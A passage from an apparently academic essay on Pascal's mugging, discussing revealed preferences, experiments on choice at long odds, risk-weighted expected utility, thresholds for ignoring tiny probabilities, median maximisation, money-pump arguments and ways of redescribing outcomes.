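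*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that behaviourism can survive the concession that beliefs matter. Thoma proposes describing the options as the agent sees them. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. We should describe Sam as choosing what she took to be avocado, and then her choice reveals no odd preference. Economists must therefore make claims about people's beliefs, but not about anything else in their minds. They can still treat preferences as patterns of choice between options described in this way.

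Beck doubts that this works. Sam has countless beliefs about the spoonful, including beliefs about its weight and the spoon's colour, and we have to decide which ones to include in the description. Thoma includes a feature if the agent's choice depends on whether they believe it is present. But Beck argues that the obvious reason a choice would depend on a feature is that the agent cares about it. If so, Thoma's test relies on the motives it was supposed to do without.

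We don't need to settle this dispute to interpret Ruth's case, because both sides agree that we can't infer her values from her refusal until we know what she believed. On Thoma's account, Ruth chose between keeping five dollars and exchanging them for whatever chance of saving 3^^^^3 people she thought the mugger was offering. If she thought there was no chance, anybody would have made the same choice, including someone who values lives without limit.

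### Three agents who refuse

The abstract of *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes a person who joins a riot against the government. The rioter reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but he may not want a new government and may only think it dangerous not to join. Someone who refuses the mugger similarly reveals that they would rather refuse, which is compatible with several quite different utility functions.

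Suppose a mugger asks for something worth 1 unit and promises 10^18 units in return. Three agents turn him down:

- The doubter values every unit equally, without limit, but puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at only one in 10^20. The promise is worth a hundredth of a unit to it.
- The capped agent accepts a chance of one in 10^15. Its utility for n units is 10^14 × n/(n + 10^14), the earlier formula on a larger scale, so the first unit is worth almost exactly 1 and no prize is worth as much as 10^14. The promise is worth about a tenth of a unit to it.
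- The discounter also accepts a chance of one in 10^15 and values every unit equally, without limit, but it treats any chance below one in a trillion as zero. The promise is worth nothing to it.

If the discounter had given the chance its full weight, it would have valued the promise at 1,000 units and paid. The doubter distrusts muggers but doesn't object to long shots as such. Only the capped agent has bounded utility. To tell the three apart, we need to offer them gambles whose odds they know and accept.

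| Offer | Doubter | Capped agent | Discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's promise, for 1 unit | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A one-in-10^15 chance of 10^18 units, for 1 unit | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| A one-in-10^13 chance of 10^14 units, for 1 unit | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| An even chance of 10^18 units, in place of 10^15 for certain | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

The odds in the second row are the same ones that two of the agents already gave the mugger, so only the doubter changes its answer. In the third row, the prize is small enough for the capped agent to value it at half its maximum, which makes the gamble worth about 5 units to it. The discounter still ignores the gamble because the chance is below its threshold. The last row has no tiny probabilities for the discounter to ignore, and the prizes are so large that the capped agent sees little difference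 between them. The last two rows are enough to tell all three agents apart, which is why we can learn more from a pattern of choices than from any single choice. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* makes a similar point about explanation in general: we infer the attitudes behind people's choices from a pattern of preferences.

The mugger's own offers can't replace the ones in the table. He can announce that his chance of delivering is one in 10^13, but the doubter has no reason to believe him. If he promises more, the agent may trust him less, so a second refusal could come from either the agent's beliefs or its values. Paying also has effects unrelated to the prize. It encourages him to come back, and people dislike being taken for fools.

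An honest machine would be a better test, but nobody has a machine that can hand out 10^18 happy days or save 10^18 lives. We can only ask people what they would do if one existed. Their answers take the form of choices, but they are stated preferences about an imaginary choice. Anyone who relies on revealed preferences alone therefore has almost no evidence at the mugger's stakes.

Buying a lottery ticket is about as close as ordinary life comes to paying the mugger. Millions of people buy tickets for the American lottery Powerball, where the chance of winning the jackpot is about one in 292 million. But they may be paying for a few days of daydreaming, and their odds are more than 30 million times better than those Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise.

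### What people choose at long odds

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between pairs of hypothetical gambles. In one question, 72 people in Israel chose between a one-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a certain gain of 5 pounds. A typical family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. The two options have the same expected value, and 72 per cent chose the gamble. In another question, which replaced the gains with losses, 83 per cent chose to lose 5 pounds for certain rather than take a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

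In the question about gains, people who value each extra pound less than the one before, as Bernoulli's rich man does, would take the 5 pounds, but most respondents did not. The answers about losses look like ordinary insurance, and they resemble Yudkowsky's version of the mugging, in which the victim pays a little to avoid an unlikely disaster. Neither majority made a mistake by the standards of expected utility theory, because a utility function with suitable curvature for gains and for losses would fit both answers. Each answer could therefore express a real preference.

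This is harder to say about another pair of questions in the same paper. Of 66 people, 86 per cent preferred a 90 per cent chance of winning 3,000 pounds to a 45 per cent chance of winning 6,000. But when the chances were two in 1,000 of winning 3,000 and one in 1,000 of winning 6,000, 73 per cent preferred the larger prize. In both questions the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one, so choosing the smaller prize implies that 3,000 pounds has more than half the utility of 6,000, measured from winning nothing, and choosing the larger implies that it has less than half. No utility function fits both choices, so anyone who made both violated the independence axiom. That is an error if rationality requires independence, and otherwise it may be a preference that expected utility theory cannot represent.

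In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums converted into local currencies. They reported that 94 per cent of the original findings reappeared, though some were weaker. How people learn the odds also matters. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who sampled the outcomes, instead of reading a description of the odds, tended to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were, partly because small samples often missed the rare outcome.

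Extending either pattern to the mugging would be a mistake, because Pascal's chance of one in 10 quadrillion is 10 trillion times smaller than a chance of one in 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people either ignore very unlikely events or exaggerate them. Someone who exaggerates a one-in-1,000 chance may completely ignore a one-in-10-quadrillion chance, and nobody could learn about a chance that small by sampling.

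Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt (2009) tested a gamble closer to the mugging. They asked people to bid for the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each additional coin toss, using real money for one version and hypothetical bids for several variations. Though the game's expected payout is infinite, people typically bid less than twice the smallest prize. Limiting the number of tosses, which makes the expected payout finite, barely changed their bids, but letting them play repeatedly changed the bids a great deal.

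These bids may look like evidence of bounded utility, but the ceiling would have to be absurdly low. Suppose a player values money in proportion to its amount up to some limit, and does not care about any more. In the version that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on, a player with a limit of $1,024 should be willing to bid up to $11:

- The first ten possible prizes each add $1 to the expected value, since each prize doubles as its chance halves.
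- All the larger prizes together have a chance of one in 1,024, and the player values each of them at $1,024, so they add another $1.

A player who will not bid as much as $4 must have a limit below $8. Hardly anybody stops caring about money at $8.

Hayden and Platt found that a different explanation fitted the bids well, in which people seemed to look for the median result, the middle of the likely range, rather than the average. Half of all games end on the first toss, so the median lies between the smallest prize and the next one. But a person who valued every gamble by its median would pay nothing to insure a house, because most houses do not burn down. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, by contrast, were willing to pay 5 pounds to avoid a one-in-1,000 loss. The median is probably a shortcut for an unfamiliar game, so the bids do not show a settled preference. A low bid is not an obvious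 error either, since no casino could pay the larger prizes and most players would win very little.

The last experiment concerns the size of the prize and involves no gamble. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only a tenth.

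If we treat the offers as utilities and fit n/(n + K) to those for the smallest and largest numbers of birds, K is about 200 birds. Someone with this utility function would rather save 10,000 birds for certain than take a 99 per cent chance of saving 20,000. It is hard to believe that the people in the survey had this preference. Kahneman later suggested that people in such surveys picture a single bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that reflects how upset the picture makes them.

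No individual in the survey was inconsistent, because each person saw only one of the three numbers. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and people may reasonably have thought all three shares small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that in most of them people did offer more for larger benefits. The result therefore shows neither a preference for ignoring numbers nor a clear error by anyone who answered. In the mugging, likewise, a person's reaction to one enormous number on its own is weak evidence of how they would compare it with another.

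### True preferences plus mistakes

One way to reconcile Ruth's principle with her refusal is to call one of them a mistake. Similarly, when people's choices conflict, behavioural economists often assume that a person has consistent preferences, treat any deviation as an error, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. They then use the corrected preferences to measure what is good for the person. Both critics and defenders call this method preference purification.

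In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the assumption that people have consistent preferences to recover. Suppose a cafeteria customer picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Economists may conclude that the customer really prefers the fruit and that the display got in the way. But even with perfect attention, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, the customer might still find the cake more appealing when it is at the front, without making any error of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists who try to purify preferences are implicitly imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell's psychology explains the customer's behaviour, but there is no psychological explanation of how the agent inside came to have consistent preferences.

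In the mugging, Ruth's corrected preferences depend on what we count as an error. One analyst might say that she neglected a small probability, correct for that, and accept her principle that lives count equally. The corrected Ruth would pay. Another might say that she formed the principle by thinking about shipwrecks and epidemics, and was wrong to extend it to 3^^^^3 people. This corrected Ruth would have bounded utility and keep her money. Both sets of preferences would be consistent, and each analyst could claim to have found what she wanted all along.

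Infante and colleagues had argued that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence of what those preferences are, and that governments should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy preferences that people do not act on. Hausman's reply questioned each of these criticisms and distanced his own view of welfare from that of the behavioural economists. In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) maintained that Hausman's reply relied on an inner rational agent too.

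Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification without assuming any such agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. We can say that Ruth's attitudes don't fit together without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her. Her purified preferences would be the ones she should have if her attitudes did fit together, and they need not already exist in her mind.

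Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that this is the more plausible version of purification, but thinks it still often fails. Even if rationality requires a person's preferences to satisfy the axioms, there may be more than one such set of preferences they could rationally adopt. The axioms require Ruth to make her attitudes fit together, and she could do so by paying muggers or by accepting a ceiling. If nothing else in her attitudes favours one of these over the other, an economist who picks one for her attributes to her a preference she doesn't yet have.

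Thoma warns that analysts tend to fill such gaps with their own values. She argues that some methods of purification that correct how people treat probabilities also make them neutral towards risk, though they may never have been neutral. An adviser who corrected Ruth in this way would wrongly tell her that she really wanted to hand over the five dollars.

### Whether reflection finds a preference or makes one

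Thoma's examples also suggest why people accept the devil's trades one at a time but reject the whole series. If you care whether a flat's fixtures are tasteful, you might still be indifferent to replacing any one ornate golden door handle, because no single replacement seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. But after enough replacements the flat is clearly tasteful, and you prefer it to the tacky one you started with. Thoma notes that when two flats have nearly the same fixtures, you may also ignore the fixtures and decide by size or location. A series of such choices can leave you with a flat so tacky that its other attractions don't make up for it.

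The dying person may be doing the same with the devil's tickets. Each trade reduces the chance of more life by only a thousandth, too little to notice, so they focus on the tenfold increase in years. When they compare the last ticket with the first, the difference in chances is obvious. They want a long life and a decent chance of getting it, but "decent" has no sharp boundary. To satisfy the axioms, they must either refuse some trade or accept the whole chain. Refusing the nineteenth would suit a person with K at 10^15, and refusing a later one would suit somebody with a higher ceiling, but wanting a decent chance does not determine which of these people they are.

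If this is also Ruth's situation, no utility function yet describes her at the mugger's stakes, neither the count of lives nor a function with a ceiling. Thoma presents her claim about people's attitudes to risk only as a hypothesis, and not everything Ruth wants is equally unsettled. She would save 1,000 people rather than one whenever the odds were the same, however we put the question, and she would keep her money if a stranger in the street made the offer tomorrow. Thoma discusses a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel as one way to respect the difference between settled and unsettled preferences. It ranks two options for a person who consistently chooses one over the other, and leaves them unranked if the choice varies with the context and nobody can identify a mistake behind it. Ruth's preference for rescuing more people at equal odds would stand, while her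 preference about an honest machine with one-in-10^15 odds might not.

Thoma distinguishes two ways that reflection can settle such a preference. Ruth could change what she cares about, for instance by coming to care less about lives saved beyond the first quadrillion. Her utility function would then describe her values accurately because they had changed. Or she could leave her concerns as vague as they were and adopt a policy for making choices, as someone might decide to stop at the nineteenth trade because they have to stop somewhere. Her function would then predict her choices accurately but make her values look more precise than they are. Carlsmith's gardener, who has to decide how many walks her garden is worth, could be doing either.

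To look for signs of whether Ruth is finding a preference or making one, we could have her consider the same cases in two orders. One week, she could decide whether she would accept each of Carlsmith's coin tosses, and then turn to the mugger. Another week, with the same information, she could start with the mugger and work back to the tosses. If she reached the same verdict both times, and still held it a month later, that would be some reason to think she already had the preference. If the verdict depended on where she started, she would be making her preference as she reflected, or at least choosing between several that suited her equally well. Agreement wouldn't be conclusive, since she might remember her first answer and want to be consistent with it.

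Someone trying to find out what they want should also consider who is asking the questions. Bostrom's Pascal reflects before he pays, and the argument persuades him, but he does all his thinking in one conversation with a man who wants his wallet. The mugger never asks whether Pascal would risk 25 trillion years of happiness on a coin toss to double them. If a friend had started with that question, Pascal might have decided that extra days were worth less and less to him, and refused to hand over his 10 livres.

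## Attitudes to risk

Pascal might also value the last of those days as much as the first and still refuse that coin toss, because he dislikes staking so much on one toss. The number of happy days would then correctly measure how good each outcome is for him, but the mugger would be wrong to assume that he wants the highest average. His refusal would be a real preference about gambles, but a utility function defined on numbers of days might be unable to represent it.

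The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two coffee drinkers to distinguish two reasons for refusing a gamble. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at something very valuable. Both would rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by making the second cup add less utility than the first. This describes the first drinker accurately, but the second would say it misdescribes her.

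### Caring less about each extra day

Suppose Pascal resembles the first drinker. If his utility were the square root of the number of days, he would refuse the mugger's final offer but accept a larger one. Now suppose his utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of days, which grows far more slowly. It rises by 1 each time the number of days is multiplied by 10, so the 10,000 days ahead of him have a utility of 4, and losing one of them lowers it by about 0.00004. The mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10^18, has a utility of only 18. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of gaining the extra 14 is worth far less than the 0.00004 he would lose by handing over his wallet, so he refuses.

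The mugger can then promise 10^(10^18) days, a 1 followed by 10^18 zeros. The logarithm of that number is 10^18, so the expected gain is about 100, just as it was when Pascal counted every day in full. He would pay for any promised number of days with more than about 430 billion zeros. Yudkowsky's numbers are far larger. The logarithm of 3^^^3, a tower of more than seven trillion threes, is about half of a tower with one three fewer. Like the square root, the logarithm only increases the number of days the mugger has to promise.

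The Kelly criterion, a gambling rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over repeated bets, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a LessWrong post by MattAlexander (2025), proposed it as a defence against the mugger. If a bet pays k times the stake with probability p, the bettor should stake a fraction p − (1 − p)/k of their wealth, which is never more than p. Somebody with $100,000 who thinks the mugger has one chance in a trillion of paying should therefore stake no more than a ten-millionth of a dollar, whatever he promises.

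But this protects only a gambler who can choose the stake. The Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so a gambler who must hand over either exactly five dollars or nothing will still pay if the prize is large enough. Threats work even better than prizes. Another commenter imagined a mugger who demands 90 per cent of your wealth, and says that he is a jealous god who will otherwise take all but a googolplexth of it (one part in 10^(10^100)). Paying lowers the base-10 logarithm of your wealth by 1. If there is one chance in a trillion that he will carry out the threat, refusing lowers it by 10^88 on average, because the logarithm has no lower limit as wealth approaches zero.

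Ordinary caution also seems to come from more than diminishing value. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. If the shape of their utility function explains this, an extra dollar must lose at least an eleventh of its value every time their wealth rises by $210, so their utility has a low upper bound. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that they must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Many people would refuse the first bet, but it is hard to believe they would refuse the second if the prize were a billion dollars. They seem to be more like the second coffee drinker.

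### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which this second kind of caution conflicts with expected utility theory. Imagine drawing one ticket from 100, with these payoffs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
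| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B, so if $0 has a utility of 0, someone who prefers A must value an 11 per cent chance of $1 million more than a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Someone who prefers D to C must value the 10 per cent chance of $5 million more. No assignment of utilities to $0, $1 million and $5 million fits both preferences, so together they violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents also violated independence when they chose between gambles paying 3,000 or 6,000 pounds.

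Yet the preferences are easy to defend. Option A guarantees a fortune, while B carries a chance of getting nothing. Under both C and D, the most likely result is nothing, so a slightly greater chance of getting nothing matters less than a much larger prize. Bostrom's Pascal also starts with something guaranteed, his wallet, and could give a similar reason for keeping it.

A review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses to the Allais paradox: abandon expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. Buchak takes the first.

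### Rhoda and the mugger

Expected utility theory explains a choice by two attitudes, how much the agent values each outcome and how likely the agent thinks it is. Buchak adds a third, which is how much weight the agent gives to what happens in the better cases as opposed to the worse ones. For a gamble with two outcomes, its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst))

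where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) is just p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. With more than two outcomes, we start from the worst and climb to the best, weighting each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that far. The weight of an outcome thus depends on the chance of something strictly better as well as on its own probability, a feature that Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, takes as his starting point.

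Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, compares Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, with Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². A bet that pays 100 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails is worth 50 to Eulalie and 25 to Rhoda. They agree about the coin and about the prize. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, Rhoda values Allais's options as follows:

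- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

Rhoda prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do, and would still do so if the utility of $5 million were anywhere between 1.21 and 2.99. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that the outcomes in Buchak's theory should include everything else that is uncertain in a person's life, and they doubt that a function like Rhoda's would then still produce these preferences. Buchak defends her theory against their objection in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

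Suppose a mugger asks for 1 unit of utility, and both women think there is a one in 10^15 chance that he will keep his word. Rhoda squares this chance, so she gives the prize a weight of 10^-30.

| Promise | Worth to Eulalie | Worth to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 units | 1,000 | 10^-12 |
| 10^31 units | 10^16 | 10 |

Rhoda refuses the first promise and accepts the second. Her threshold for paying is 10^30 units, compared with 10^15 for Eulalie. Any other risk function only moves the threshold, because an agent pays when the prize exceeds the price divided by r(p). To refuse every promise at some odds, the agent needs either an r that is zero at those odds or a ceiling on utility.

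Rhoda's caution does make doubt more effective against the mugger. If each tenfold increase in the promise divides the probability by four, the promise becomes two and a half times as valuable to Eulalie each time, and the mugger eventually gets her money. Rhoda weights the promise by the square of the probability, which falls to a sixteenth, so for her the promise loses more than a third of its value each time.

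The effect is reversed for threats. Suppose the mugger will inflict a loss of L with probability p unless Rhoda pays. The worst outcome of refusing is the loss itself, so the formula values refusal at −L + (1 − p)² × L, or about −2pL when p is small. Eulalie values it at −pL, so a threat half as large is enough to make Rhoda pay. The attitude that leads Rhoda to turn down Bostrom's mugger makes her more willing to pay Yudkowsky's, just as it would make her more willing to buy fire insurance. A general dislike of risk therefore cannot explain why someone would refuse both muggers, as most people say they would.

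### Treating tiny chances as zero

An agent whose r is zero below some probability can dismiss any promise less likely than that to be kept. To dismiss unlikely threats as well, it must treat a near-certain escape from harm as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of ignoring very small chances to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, and names Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton among its recent defenders. Smith argues that a rational decision need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability.

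People disagree about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, which by his figures was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. This is too high to fit how most people behave. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an EA Forum post, observes that we routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them.

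Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, tried to derive a threshold for ignoring small probabilities from the usual defence of expected value, that the average result approaches it over many similar bets. Suppose you think someone has a 10^-21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. If you could accept such a deal every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the probability that none of them succeeded would be 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggested ignoring any probability so low that you would expect fewer than one success over all the deals of that kind in a lifetime. He admitted that this threshold was probably too high, since it would mean not wearing a seat belt. It could be lowered to, say, 0.001 expected occurrences in a lifetime, but he could not say what should determine that number.

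Commenters found other difficulties. One proposed an "Inverse Lottery", in which 10,000 people take tickets, a random loser pays $20,000, and everybody else receives $1. People who followed Sotala's first rule would ignore the chance of losing, and the organiser would make about $10,000. Another pointed out that someone with an 80-year life would ignore a catastrophe that struck every 80.01 years but devote their whole life to preventing one that struck every 79.99. Phasing the weight in gradually doesn't help much when the catastrophe is bad enough, because even a small weight makes it matter more than everything else. The commenter who tried this concluded that the problem needed "something like bounded utility".

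The objection about grouping is more serious. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Each risk is small enough to ignore on its own, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disease is 63 per cent. Our choice of diet should not depend on how we sort illnesses into kinds. MattAlexander credits the point about dividing risks into small pieces to the blogger Scott Alexander.

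Buchak's formula offers a partial answer. It applies r to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, not to each outcome separately, so dividing "some disease" into a million kinds changes nothing as long as the agent considers them all in one decision. But the formula doesn't determine how much the agent should include in one decision. A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century is a risk of about one in five billion per minute. An agent that ignores chances below one in a billion would act on the risk if it planned for the whole century, but would ignore it throughout the century if it decided what to do one minute at a time.

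*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* examines nine ways to decide when to ignore a long shot and finds a problem with each. Some suggest that we should perhaps disregard very small probabilities because we cannot calculate them reliably, but a risk can again be divided into parts too small to estimate. Another, from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, requires only that an agent respect stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley. If the agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of the agent's choice, a bet with very long odds may not dominate the safe choice even though its expected value is higher. Refusing the bet is then permissible, and Tarsney suggests that in practice this might begin at a probability of around one in a billion. However, his argument gives no reason to refuse, and it doesn't apply to people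 who care only about the difference they make themselves.

MattAlexander also questions why the threshold should depend on one lifetime, since a bet that fails for one person may pay off for someone else if people keep making it for generations. The last of his nine options is "vibes", which sets the threshold at perhaps 10 per cent but makes exceptions for things that seem normal, such as wearing a seat belt.

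How much the threshold's arbitrariness matters depends on its purpose. If everybody ought to ignore chances below one in a trillion, there should be some reason for choosing a trillion. But if the threshold describes one person's attitude to risk, it needs no more justification than any other personal taste. Grouping is still a problem even then, because someone who ignores a risk when it is measured per minute but acts on it when it is measured per century has not yet specified which chances they disregard.

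### Maximising the median

One commenter replied to Sotala's critics that small everyday risks add up over a lifetime, so a policy of heeding them will probably leave you better off, while a policy of paying muggers almost certainly won't. The commenter thought the right policy was the one with the best median outcome.

The average and median results of a gamble can differ even without a mugger. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that has a 20 per cent chance of paying back ten times an investment and otherwise loses it all, so the money doubles on average. An investor who puts everything into ten such startups in a row multiplies her wealth by 1,024 on average, but her median result is losing everything, because she has only about one chance in 10 million of having anything left.

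In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter first suggests maximising the median outcome instead of expected utility. This deals with both muggers without a ceiling on utility or a list of probabilities to ignore, since an outcome with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion can't change the median. It also handles gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. In Buchak's formula, an agent that maximises the median has an r of 0 for probabilities below one half and 1 for those above it, so it does have a threshold for ignoring probabilities, set extraordinarily high at one half.

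Such an agent would refuse even to insure its house. A critic in another LessWrong discussion pointed out that this is a real decision, not an artificial puzzle. The critic added that once an injury had put the agent in the worse half of its possible futures, it would have no reason to prevent further harm, because making a bad outcome worse does not change the median.

The proposal's defender answered that we should look at all of a person's decisions together. When someone takes many independent gambles of similar size, the total is likely to be close to the average, so the median and the average converge. This agent would reject a single $1 bet with a one-in-100 chance of paying $200, because the median result is a $1 loss, but the median result of taking a thousand such bets is a profit of about $1,000.

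That works for small, frequent risks, but not for fire insurance. If a house has one chance in 1,000 of burning down each year, the chance of at least one fire in 50 years is only about 5 per cent, so the agent's median life contains no fire and 50 wasted premiums. The critic conceded that if your wealth is very uncertain for other reasons, a possible fire slightly shifts the whole range of results, including the median, which gives insurance some value. But that value may be much less than the insurance is worth to someone who would be ruined without it. And if the median led to the same choice as the average in every case, it would also lead the agent to pay the mugger.

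Houshalter doubted that anyone really wants to maximise the median, and mentioned Stuart Armstrong's suggestion of averaging the results at several points in the ranking. This would count moderately unlikely disasters but leave out the most extreme ones. The post's more general proposal was to describe an agent by two functions, one for how much it likes each outcome and one for how much it likes each spread of utilities. Both would be subjective, with no universally correct answer.

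### Paying twice to end up where you started

Rhoda, the agent that ignores tiny chances, and the agent that maximises the median all violate independence. The usual argument against such agents is a money pump. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that almost any violation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can lead an agent to choose a dominated plan, one that is worse than another available plan whatever happens.

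Suppose that, in Allais's example, Rhoda holds a ticket for option B but prefers A, which guarantees $1 million, so she pays a small fee to switch. She then learns whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it isn't, she gets $1 million, which B would have given her without the fee. If it is, she can choose between keeping A, for a certain $1 million, and returning to B, for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She values B at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and A at 1, so she pays another fee to switch back. Either way, she would have been better off keeping B.

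Rhoda pays both fees only if she chooses naively, without thinking about what she will do later. Buchak describes two alternatives. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed. She sees that buying A would leave her with B minus two fees, so she doesn't buy it. A resolute chooser picks the plan she likes best and sticks to it. She buys A, hears the news about her ticket, and keeps the $1 million.

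The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that sophisticated choice doesn't save Rhoda. Suppose she already has A, and someone offers her a small bonus to learn whether her ticket is among the first 11. She knows that if it is, she will switch to B, and she now prefers A without the bonus to B with it. So she refuses free information and free money, although she could have taken both and kept A. Buchak replies that "A with the bonus" is not an option for her at any single moment. If each stage of Rhoda's life makes its own decisions, her present self can no more choose for her future self than for another person. If instead she is one agent who can commit to a plan, she should choose resolutely, and then she collects the bonus and loses nothing.

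The philosopher Petra Kosonen has used the same argument against ignoring tiny chances. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in a trillion, and a reliable machine pays an enormous prize if two stages both succeed. The first stage has a one in 10 million chance of success, and the second has a one in a billion chance. The chance of winning is one in 10 quadrillion, the same as Pascal's, so the agent won't pay even a penny for a ticket. But if the first stage succeeds, the chance of winning rises to one in a billion, well above the agent's threshold, and the agent might then give everything it owns for the ticket it had turned down.

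Houshalter claimed that an agent can avoid money pumps without satisfying the independence axiom by choosing one policy for its whole life, which is a form of resolute choice. The agent decides before the machine starts that it will not play, and it still does not play after the first stage succeeds. To many people that looks stubborn. A commenter in another LessWrong thread argued that it only looks this way because the case for expected utility assumes that once you learn how something turned out, you stop caring about how it could have turned out. An agent that evaluates its whole policy continues to care about the outcomes that could have happened.

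But an agent that chooses a policy once has no other choices for that one to be consistent with. Another participant in the thread thought that the policy view therefore lacked an account of coherence, and that neither it nor expected utility, as they stood, could refute the other. Choosing a policy protects a resolute agent whether it has decided never to pay muggers or always to pay them. The money pump therefore doesn't show that Rhoda's attitude to risk is a mistake, although it does show that she must be willing to carry out plans she would later like to abandon.

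### Writing risk into the outcomes

John Broome and others have defended expected utility in a different way, by arguing that Allais's table describes the outcomes incompletely. Under option B, the holder of ticket 1 gets nothing after passing up a certain million. Under option D, the same person gets nothing but probably would have got nothing anyway. If the first is worse because of the regret, the table should list them as different outcomes. Let $1 million have a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 1.2, and plain $0 a utility of 0. Option D is then worth 0.12 and option C 0.11, while option A beats B if "$0 and regret" has a utility below −1. Preferring both A to B and D to C is therefore consistent with expected utility theory for someone who would dislike that disappointment more than they would like a million dollars.

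The argument doesn't depend on regret. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines someone near death who faces Allais's choices on behalf of their children. The draw will take place in secret after the funeral, so nobody will feel regret, yet the person may still prefer the safe option. On this view, the outcome should include the fact that they ran an avoidable risk. The economist Mark Machina gives a case with the same structure, in which a mother with one treat would rather toss a coin than give it to her daughter or her son. No utilities for "daughter gets it" and "son gets it" can make the coin toss better than both, but she is not confused, because she cares whether each child had a fair chance.

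Pascal could likewise say that he would hate to have lost his wallet on a long shot. Suppose he counts this as a loss of 200 Utils, on top of the 1 Util that the money is worth to him. The mugger's offer has an expected gain of 100, so he refuses. But if the mugger promises ten times as many days, the expected gain is 1,000 and Pascal pays. A fixed dislike of long shots only changes how large a promise it takes to make him pay, as Rhoda's risk function did. If the value of happy days has no ceiling, he can refuse every promise at these odds only if his dislike grows with the promise, without limit. When the mugger is lying, Pascal loses the same wallet whatever was promised, yet he would have to mind the loss a trillion times more if the promise was a trillion times bigger. It is hard to see what he would mind other than having made the choice that the theory was supposed to assess.

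The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a more systematic redescription, which reproduces all of Rhoda's choices. It assigns a utility to each pair of an outcome and the gamble that led to it, adjusted by the weight Rhoda gives that outcome in that gamble. A prize won at one chance in 10^15 has only a 10^15th of the utility it would have if it were certain. An agent who maximises expected value with these utilities refuses the promise of 10^18 units and accepts the promise of 10^31, as Rhoda does.

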